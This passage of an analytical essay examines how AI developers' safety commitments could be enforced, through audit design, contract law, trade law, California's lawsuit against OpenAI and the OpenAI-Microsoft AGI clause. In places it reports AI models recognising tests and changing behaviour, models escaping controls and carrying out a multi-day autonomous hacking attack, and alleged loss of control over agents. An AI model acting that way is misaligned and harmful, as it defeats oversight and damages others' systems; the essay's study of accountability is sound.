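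But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the regulator's penalties probably explain why. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were to threaten closure or cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits changed plants' behavior mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Under the White House accord, an auditor's bad report on an AI developer goes to a committee of the developer's own board, so more truthful auditors might not make developers any more careful.

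### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no re-checks could have taken the extra money without reporting more truthfully. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable even with re-checks.

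The effect of paying for accuracy is easier to separate because this pay began a year later. When it began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system did not change. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the turn of the year. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks help, because auditors under the old system reported more accurately after engineers made a surprise visit to one of their plants.

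### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, so it could ban a bad one without losing much capacity. If only three organisations could competently assess a frontier model, banning one would remove a third of the supply, and all three would know that a ban was unlikely. Random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient assessor, but new assessors would have to keep learning how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer when a client is complicated. That would suit embedded evaluators, though an evaluator who spends years inside a company may start to see things its way.

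A market with few auditors may have an advantage because each auditor has a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that, even in very concentrated markets in the United States, reporting has not stayed reliable without oversight.

Occasional re-checks are much weaker when there are few developers. Suppose six developers each submit three models a year for audit. Re-checking 20% would cover three or four of the 18 audits, so an assessor who softened one important report would probably not be caught. In Gujarat, auditors filed thousands of readings, which made habitual misreporting easy to spot. But an AI regulator could afford to re-check every audit. If each re-check cost \$1 million, repeating all 18 audits would cost \$18 million a year, less than 4% of the cost of one \$500 million delay.

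It is less clear what a re-check of an AI assessment would compare. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. Two honest AI assessors might get very different results by scoring cheating differently, as METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If an assessor's pay depended on matching a second assessor's result, each would have a reason to guess what the other would report. Plosser and Santos warn that formally comparing banks' risk estimates could have this effect. Paying for accuracy is therefore the hardest of the four Gujarat reforms to apply to a vague threshold.

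Re-checks by a second assessor would work better on narrower questions, such as whether the developer ran every test it listed, tested the version it planned to release, and reported all the results. If the developer stores an exact copy of the model, the assessor can also repeat a test months later, when a factory's wastewater would be long gone. Surprise visits are less useful for AI than for factories. They prevent a factory from running its filters just for the audit, but a model that can recognise a test may change its behaviour whether or not anyone announced the test.

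Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake, which the simple model leaves out. If $V$ is the value that a company's leaders place on making an honest finding, the condition for telling the truth becomes

$$p\,(qL + R) + V \ge G.$$

Anthropic's precautionary activation of ASL-3 suggests that $V$ can be well above zero. Employees who care about safety also raise $p$, because they may report a false finding to a regulator or a journalist. The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence on either point, because it changed the auditors' incentives and not the motives of the people running the plants.

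Caring about safety can also lead people to sincerely favour launching when in doubt, if they believe the world is safer with their own careful company in the lead. They would probably refuse to falsify a score but might still choose the most reassuring of four honest tests. The German banks' estimates became too low without any sign that staff had marked down existing loans, so good intentions may protect less well against this kind of bias than against lying.

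A regulator could measure bias in AI developers' risk estimates much as Behn and colleagues did in banking, by comparing each estimate with one from someone who loses nothing if the estimate is high. A government institute would be a better source for the second estimate than a rival developer, which may want the model to look dangerous. The institute would have to record its estimate before seeing the developer's. Because there are so few frontier models, it might need several years of results to distinguish a biased developer from an unlucky one.

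## Will courts and regulators enforce a condition the promisor judges?

Suppose a developer sincerely prefers the most reassuring of four honest tests and finds that its model is below a threshold. The developer has not lied, so a court can act against it only if the law requires more than honesty. A judge could ask whether the developer believed its finding (honesty), whether a sensible person with the same evidence could have reached it (reasonableness), or whether it was true (correctness). Honesty is the easiest standard for a developer to meet, but a judge would find correctness the hardest to apply because they would have to know what the model can do.

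### Promises that depend on the promisor's opinion

If a painter says he will paint your house next week if he feels like it, he has promised nothing, and you have no claim if he doesn't do it. Lawyers call this an illusory promise. Under Section 77 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law, a promise that leaves the promisor a choice can support a contract only if every option would have been worth bargaining for, or if there is a substantial possibility that events will remove the worthless options before the promisor chooses.

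Suppose a developer promises a large customer that it will withhold any model that crosses a threshold, and the contract lets the developer decide whether a model has crossed it. If the developer may decide however it likes, the promise has no content. If it must decide honestly, the promise has some content, because the evidence may leave it no honest choice but to withhold the model.

Courts usually choose the reading that keeps the contract enforceable. Under Section 228, when a duty depends on the promisor being satisfied with something, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in the same position would be satisfied. If that test is impracticable, or the contract clearly makes the promisor's own opinion the only one that counts, they require only that the promisor's judgment be honest. A factory owner therefore has to accept a boiler that works, but someone who commissions a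 portrait can refuse it if he honestly dislikes it.

In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), Peter Mattei agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could get leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that Mattei had never bound himself to anything. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It found that judging a lease involved too many factors for a reasonable-person test to work, but that Mattei's duty to judge the leases honestly was enough to make his promise binding.

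A judge would probably treat many AI thresholds like the leases in Mattei. A court could apply a reasonable-person test to Magic's promise about a coding score. But whether a model would substantially help a state's weapons programme depends on at least as many factors as whether a lease is satisfactory, so the court might ask only whether the developer's opinion was honest. A clause that relied on "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's framework does, would also favour the honesty test.

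An honesty test still rules out a lot of conduct. A buyer who rejected leases without reading them would fail it. So would a developer that cleared a model without looking at the test results, or one whose executives wrote to each other that the real reason for clearing it was the launch date. Outsiders rarely see such messages, but a court can order a company to hand them over.

Section 205 adds a duty of good faith and fair dealing to every contract. A related rule stops a party from escaping a duty by preventing the condition that would trigger it. For example, a developer might agree to run a named test every month and to add extra safeguards once a model passes it. If the developer then quietly stopped testing, a court could treat the condition as met. The rule generally applies only when the party's own breach helped prevent the condition, so the contract should say when the developer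 has to run the test.

None of this applies to most safety frameworks, because a contract needs an exchange and nobody gives a developer anything in return for publishing a policy. Section 90 can make a promise binding without an exchange if the promisor should have expected people to rely on it, somebody did rely on it, and injustice would follow if it weren't enforced. An engineer who turned down a better job because a company had promised to pause could try this argument. But the court could limit the remedy, and would be more likely to award the engineer money than to order a pause. Members of the public usually can't sue to enforce someone else's contract unless the parties intended to benefit them.

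### A buyer in control of its own milestones

On 1 April 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a start-up that made surgical robots, for \$3.4 billion in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. It agreed to pay up to \$2.35 billion more if the robots met certain milestones, which Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) describes as tied to regulatory decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After the sale, J&J controlled the robots, the engineers and the applications, and it would save money if the milestones were missed. None was met, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders.

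J&J had promised commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones but kept discretion over how to pursue them. The contract measured those efforts by how J&J usually treated its own priority devices. After a trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that J&J had fallen short by making Auris's main robot compete with one J&J was already developing, and then combining the two projects. In 2024 the court awarded the shareholders more than \$1 billion.

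In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this ruling in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. The exception was the first milestone, which accounted for \$300 million of the award, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The contract tied that milestone to a particular route to FDA clearance, and the FDA later required a different one. The lower court had used the implied duty of good faith to make J&J pursue the new route, but the Supreme Court refused to add a duty that the parties could have written themselves. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, say the decision illustrates how limited the implied duty is. The final judgment came to about \$811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026),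 the shareholders' law firm.

An AI agreement that names a specific test runs the same risk as the first milestone. Anthropic's tests for automated research stopped being informative once Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. If a contract had tied a duty to one of those tests, a Delaware court would probably not have replaced it with a better one. The parties would have to specify in advance what replaces a test that stops being informative.

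The rest of the judgment is more encouraging, because the court could compare J&J's treatment of Auris's robot with its treatment of other products, without relying on J&J's opinion of its own efforts. An AI developer could promise to work as hard at bringing out dangerous abilities in its safety tests as it does at getting impressive scores for its marketing. A court could then compare the staff, tools and computing time that went into each, and could find a breach without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

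The Delaware Supreme Court also upheld a separate finding that J&J had committed fraud. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Extracontractual Fraud Claim in Earnout Dispute* explains that J&J induced Auris to accept contingent payments through statements made outside the contract before the deal closed. A company with wide discretion under a contract can therefore still owe money for what it said to get the other side to sign.

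### Letting an expert decide

Companies that expect to disagree about a number often name someone to settle it. Under an expert determination clause, an accountant or engineer answers a specific question, such as how much profit a business made, and the parties agree to accept the answer. The expert panel in Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI was similar.

Courts defer heavily to these experts. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1989), the English Court of Appeal refused to reopen accountants' calculation of a company's sales because the accountants had done what the contract asked of them. A mistake in the calculation would not have been enough to reopen it. A judge later explained in *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991) that the decision stands if the expert has "answered the right question in the wrong way", but has no effect if the expert has answered the wrong question. Fraud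 or collusion also invalidates the decision.

Suppose a clause depends on whether a model without safety filters can break into 20% of a set of networks. If an expert tests the public version, with its filters on, the developer or its partner can have the result set aside because the expert answered the wrong question. But if the expert tests the right version and counts cheating in a way that most specialists would reject, the result is probably still binding.

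Delaware courts generally let an expert decide only factual questions within the expert's field and decide legal questions themselves, including what the contract means. Under OpenAI's Critical threshold, an expert could count successful attacks, but a judge might have to decide what "hardened" means unless the clause also assigned that question to the expert.

In expert determination, an expert decides whether the developer's judgment was correct, so a judge doesn't have to. Hardly anyone can correct the expert's mistakes, so choosing the expert matters more than choosing an auditor whose report someone else will weigh. The parties can also agree to ignore the result.

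### States that judge their own security

Governments often reserve the right to judge what their own security requires. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This clause is self-judging because the test appears to be the government's own opinion. The article also lists the circumstances in which a government may act, including "war or other emergency in international relations".

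Russia relied on this exception after it restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Russia replied that the panel hearing the case had no power to examine Russia's decision. The panel rejected that argument in its report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), but still ruled for Russia.

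The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations and whether Russia had acted during it, both of which it could establish from the evidence. Relations between the two countries since 2014 plainly qualified as an emergency. The panel let Russia define its essential security interests, as long as Russia did so in good faith and explained them well enough. The less an emergency resembles armed conflict, the panel said, the more precisely a government has to explain what it is protecting. The panel also let Russia decide whether the restrictions were necessary, checking only that they were not implausible as a way of protecting those interests.

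The United States, a third party in the case, argued that the words "which it considers" cover the whole exception, including whether an emergency exists. If so, a panel can do little more than record that a government has invoked the exception. Panels have continued to disagree with this view. In December 2022 several ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify for the exception, because there was no emergency serious enough. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The rulings have no binding force unless someone revives that body or the parties settle.

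The International Court of Justice also reviewed such a clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008), where a treaty let France refuse to share a criminal case file if France itself judged that sharing would harm its essential interests. The court accepted that France had wide discretion, subject to good faith, but found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons for refusing. As the remedy, the court declared that France had broken the treaty.

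The GATT panel's division would suit AI agreements. A clause could say that if a model breaks into another company's systems, the developer must take the measures it considers necessary to prevent a repeat. A tribunal would decide whether the break-in happened. The developer would choose its response but would have to explain the choice, and a response with no plausible connection to the problem would breach the clause. Under such a clause, OpenAI could not have escaped its duty after the Hugging Face attack by finding that its model was below a threshold.

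Only governments can bring cases in either forum, so a treaty on AI would protect the public only if some government was willing to complain and the losing government cared about the ruling.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and therefore violating California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the allegation might become the law's first test.

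The argument depends on one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The row covers models at the High level in cybersecurity, and one column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for them. For large-scale internal use, these include safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment," which protect against a model that deceives its developers or works against them. The column contains no further condition for them.

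The column next to it describes the risk that a model able to get around OpenAI's own controls could stop the company from tracking other dangers. But the framework describes this as happening "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack.

The Midas Project applies the safeguards column as written and concludes that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the misalignment safeguards, because it was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applies both columns together. On its reading, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the safeguards, because they address a risk that exists only in autonomous models.

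A second table in the framework could help either side. Under long-range autonomy, it requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any area. OpenAI can point out that this requirement appears under autonomy, while its critics can respond that the only stated condition is having High or Critical capabilities.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the clause's wording, although OpenAI's better explains why the clause mentions autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written before anyone had a stake in this argument, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

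OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with the model, that it had "recently realized" the wording of its rules was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

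### Who decides that a model lacks autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Proxy evaluations test related abilities. TerminalBench, for example, measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or settled threshold for long-range autonomy.

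The evidence in the system card was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours. But the model failed the simulations that most required it to evade defences. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it solved none of a harder set of multi-stage challenges, and in other tests it often gave up or asked for hints. OpenAI may well have been right that the model could not complete a serious attack alone.

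OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. If the company had treated doubt about autonomy the same way as doubt about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the clause.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal use. If the clause applied, the company would have had trouble showing that it had complied.

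OpenAI's weakest point in court would be the drafting of its framework rather than its measurement. Judges routinely decide what ambiguous documents mean, and in contract cases they often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI was hiding what it had done, because it published its interpretation on the day of the release. Nobody could settle whether the finding about autonomy was correct without a better test. SB 53's good-faith exception would not obviously help OpenAI, since it protects reasonable statements and the allegation is that OpenAI failed to follow its framework.

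The document's legal status is another difficulty. Nolan's February article treats the commitments as binding under SB 53, but Nolan's July article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal obligations. California might have a better case over a model released in February than over one released in the summer, even if OpenAI made the same decision about both.

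The Hugging Face attack reopened the argument in July. The models had worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, so the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. Nolan also reports a dispute about the Critical threshold, which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the attack might not have shown that, but he believed the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about whether they had.

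### What California sued over

In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Codex release, and it has announced no action over that model since. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and soon afterwards demanded documents from OpenAI. His office described the demand as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

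Bonta sued on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it.

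California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The state does not need to prove that any model crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds, because a judge can compare OpenAI's statements about testing conditions with what happened in the tests. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. The state's nuisance claim depends on whether OpenAI's testing interfered unreasonably with the public, not on whether OpenAI made a promise, and OpenAI's own view of the risk does not decide that question.

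These older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta asks a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also wants \$2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total is

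$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000.$$

If the court instead counted each person who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, a million viewers would bring the penalty to \$2.5 billion for each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that produce large penalties. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about \$302 million in penalties against J&J over pelvic mesh by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing.

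OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power may struggle to get evidence.

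The attorney general may also be able to enforce the commitments OpenAI made to his office when it restructured, which are described in Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But general consumer protection law may be harder to block, since it applies to every business.

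### Public promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

The FTC has long enforced voluntary promises by treating broken ones as deception. It did this with privacy policies, which American companies often had no legal duty to publish. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay \$5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

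A developer that published a safety framework and ignored it could face the same kind of case. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. If a developer told customers that tests showed its model was below a threshold, the FTC could ask whether the tests supported that claim, as METR did with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. A carefully worded opinion would be safer for the developer than a claim about what its tests proved.

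Supporters of the White House accord can argue that the FTC could enforce it in this way. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a voluntary path towards self-regulation, but a voluntary promise can still be deceptive. If a signatory told customers that it followed the accord but had never hired the outside auditor the accord requires, the FTC could base a case on a simple false statement.

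The argument gets weaker when the promise is vague. The FTC could prove much more easily that a company had no auditor than that its controls were poor. The company could also argue that it made the promise to the president, not to consumers, or that nobody chose a chatbot because of it. The president who sponsored the accord also appoints the FTC's commissioners.

Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has also had much less power to recover money in court for a first deception. It can usually get an order, and then heavy penalties if the company violates that order. In the inequality $p(qL+R)>G$, the penalty $L$ may therefore be close to zero for a developer's first broken promise and very large for the next one. Penalties that fall mainly on repeat violations are poorly suited to a threshold that a developer might cross only once.

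Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry covering the industry. An inquiry lets the agency demand documents, but it does not mean the FTC thinks anyone broke the law.

Only the FTC can sue under section 5, but state attorneys general can sue under similar state laws. Florida used one against OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, with penalties of up to \$10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

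Private plaintiffs are also suing. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is by a plaintiff in Hawaii who wants the company's products paused in the state until it implements measures that include its own published safety framework. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to halt further development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a report in the Russian trade publication Sostav. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and federal courts require a concrete injury. People who fear a future catastrophe will find it hard to show either before it happens.

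### What each forum can review

| Route | Who can start a case | Honesty | Reasonableness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, or someone the parties meant to benefit | Yes | Yes, if the test is practicable and the contract allows it | Only if the contract replaces opinion with an objective condition |
| Expert determination | The parties | Courts can set aside a fraudulent result | The expert decides | The expert decides, and courts rarely reopen it |
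| Security exception in GATT | A WTO member government | Yes, through good faith | Only whether the measure is plausible | Only for listed facts, such as an emergency |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Yes | Yes, for statements about risk or compliance | Only indirectly |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, or a person who lost money or property | Yes, though the state need not prove intent | Yes | Only for factual claims, such as how a company ran its tests |
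| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | Yes, though it need not prove intent | Yes, if the company made a factual claim | Only for factual claims |

Changing a few words in an agreement can give a court more to review. If the condition reads "If the company determines that the model has reached the threshold", a judge may well ask only whether the company was honest. If it reads "If a competent evaluator with the company's evidence could not rule out that the model has reached the threshold", the judge can hear from other evaluators. The second wording also settles in advance that unresolved doubt triggers the condition, whereas OpenAI's clause on long-range autonomy left OpenAI to decide how to treat doubt.

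## Are the commitments kept, and do they last until the trigger is reached?

A well-worded condition has no effect if the parties drop it before the dangerous model arrives. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause without needing anyone's agreement, so an obvious remedy is to require a developer to get someone else's consent before it changes its terms. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI already required both companies to agree to any change. Both had good lawyers, and each had billions of dollars at stake.

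### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through seven years of announcements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI would be the one to declare that it had.

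The clause had a public purpose as well as a commercial one. OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for its nonprofit to govern, as *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes. The statement is from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups. Because the clause excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, OpenAI could have kept AGI off the market if that seemed best for humanity.

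A developer with a safety threshold saves money by finding that its model falls short of it. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because it stood to gain by finding that it had built AGI. Microsoft therefore had to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The definition gave it little protection. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls the clause "neither concrete nor easily observable", and questions whether anyone could measure a system's performance on most valuable work without first putting it to work. The companies apparently saw the problem too. In December 2024, The Information reported that their 2023 agreement used a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about \$100 billion.

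The reported proxy trigger was whether OpenAI's systems were *able* to generate \$100 billion in profit. That is a forecast, so accountants can't check it as they could check profits already earned. Profit is also a strange measure of intelligence, since a company could make \$100 billion from a modest system that everybody uses. The trigger makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could plausibly pay them in full.

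### What the expert panel changed

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights just by declaring that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but not make one itself. That was fine for Microsoft, but the same design would be nearly useless in a safety framework, because a developer that never declared a threshold crossed would never face the panel. A safety panel would have to be able to start its own inquiry, or be called in automatically by a proxy trigger such as training compute.

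The new agreement, which introduced the expert panel, also gave it less to decide. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which removed the possibility of withholding AGI from Microsoft for humanity's sake. The panel would mostly determine how long Microsoft kept its revenue share and exclusive rights, which still depended on AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

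### Why the companies removed the trigger

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive.

The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel, so the end of the clause is an inference, though a strong one. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company's business, both conclude that the clause is gone. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report, more cautiously calls the new wording "an apparent reference" to the clause. The panel had lasted one day short of six months, and OpenAI had not publicly declared anything for it to verify.

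OpenAI's explanation was that the new terms gave both companies greater predictability. That is believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI expected to pay Microsoft \$6 billion a year through 2030, and thought there was a 50% chance that the panel would verify AGI at the end of 2028. The clause would then save OpenAI two years of payments half the time, so its expected value to OpenAI was

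$$0.5 \times 2 \times \$6\text{ billion} = \$6\text{ billion}.$$

OpenAI should give up the clause in exchange for a cap or other concession worth more than \$6 billion. Microsoft should offer that much only if it considers AGI more likely than OpenAI does, or if it will pay extra to avoid the uncertainty and a dispute over what AGI means. If both companies dislike the uncertainty, both would benefit from removing the trigger at some price.

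The companies also had a commercial reason to drop the clause, and might have done so even if everyone had agreed on what AGI was. Amazon had said that it planned to invest \$50 billion in OpenAI, and according to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft's exclusive rights, which lasted until an unknown date, were an obstacle to that deal. The April terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

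The trigger did not last, even though the judgement had been moved outside OpenAI and both signatories had to agree to remove the trigger. Both had something to gain from a fixed date. The public, which might have gained from the original clause, had no say in either revision.

### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its April 2018 Charter. It was worried that companies might race to build AGI without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

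In March 2026 critics argued that the trigger had been met. Their argument has several weak points, though it is understandable, because rivals' models were about as good as OpenAI's and some people in the industry expected AGI within a few years.

The two-year test is only an example of what a trigger "might be". It also concerns one project's chances, while forecasts of AGI usually cover the whole field. If three rivals each had an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed is

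$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

Someone could correctly expect AGI within two years even though no single rival came near a better-than-even chance.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it applies only if the rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, so a close race may not count. OpenAI would presumably also judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. If critics had Anthropic in mind, OpenAI could have pointed out that a month earlier Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause.

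Carrying out the promise could also be illegal, because an agreement by one company to stop competing with another is close to a textbook violation of the Sherman Act. The critics had a good case that OpenAI should explain how it would apply the promise, but they did not show that OpenAI was breaking it.

### Who could make OpenAI keep its Charter

The Charter gained some legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both set conditions for not objecting.

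The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit requires the new company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's condition goes slightly further, because the OpenAI commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include the company's use of those principles.

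California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither document gives a rival developer or a member of the public the right to sue.

If OpenAI took the Charter off its website, California would have an easy case. It would be much harder to show that the company published the principles but didn't use them. To enforce the promise to help a rival, the state would have to persuade a judge that the promise was binding and that some rival was both close enough to AGI and safe enough to deserve help. Not For Private Gain describes the Charter as an important concession, but argues that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's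 certificate of incorporation.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI may edit the Charter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control, a new mission for the company or a move out of the state. That list does not include changes to the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address, which could mean the version online in October 2025 or the version there now. If it means the current version, OpenAI could remove the promise by updating a web page. A court might well reject that reading, since a lawyer in Delaware's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

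### The principles of April 2026

As far as anyone knows, OpenAI has not tried to edit the Charter. On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the new Microsoft terms, its chief executive published a different set of five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not include the promise to help a rival. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That keeps some of the old idea, but it has no trigger and would not require OpenAI to stop competing.

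index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls the new position on competition a 180-degree shift. This is too strong, because leaving a promise out of a new document does not revoke it. Altman does not mention the Charter at all. He does promise that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and it would have been a good start to explain what had happened to the best-known one.

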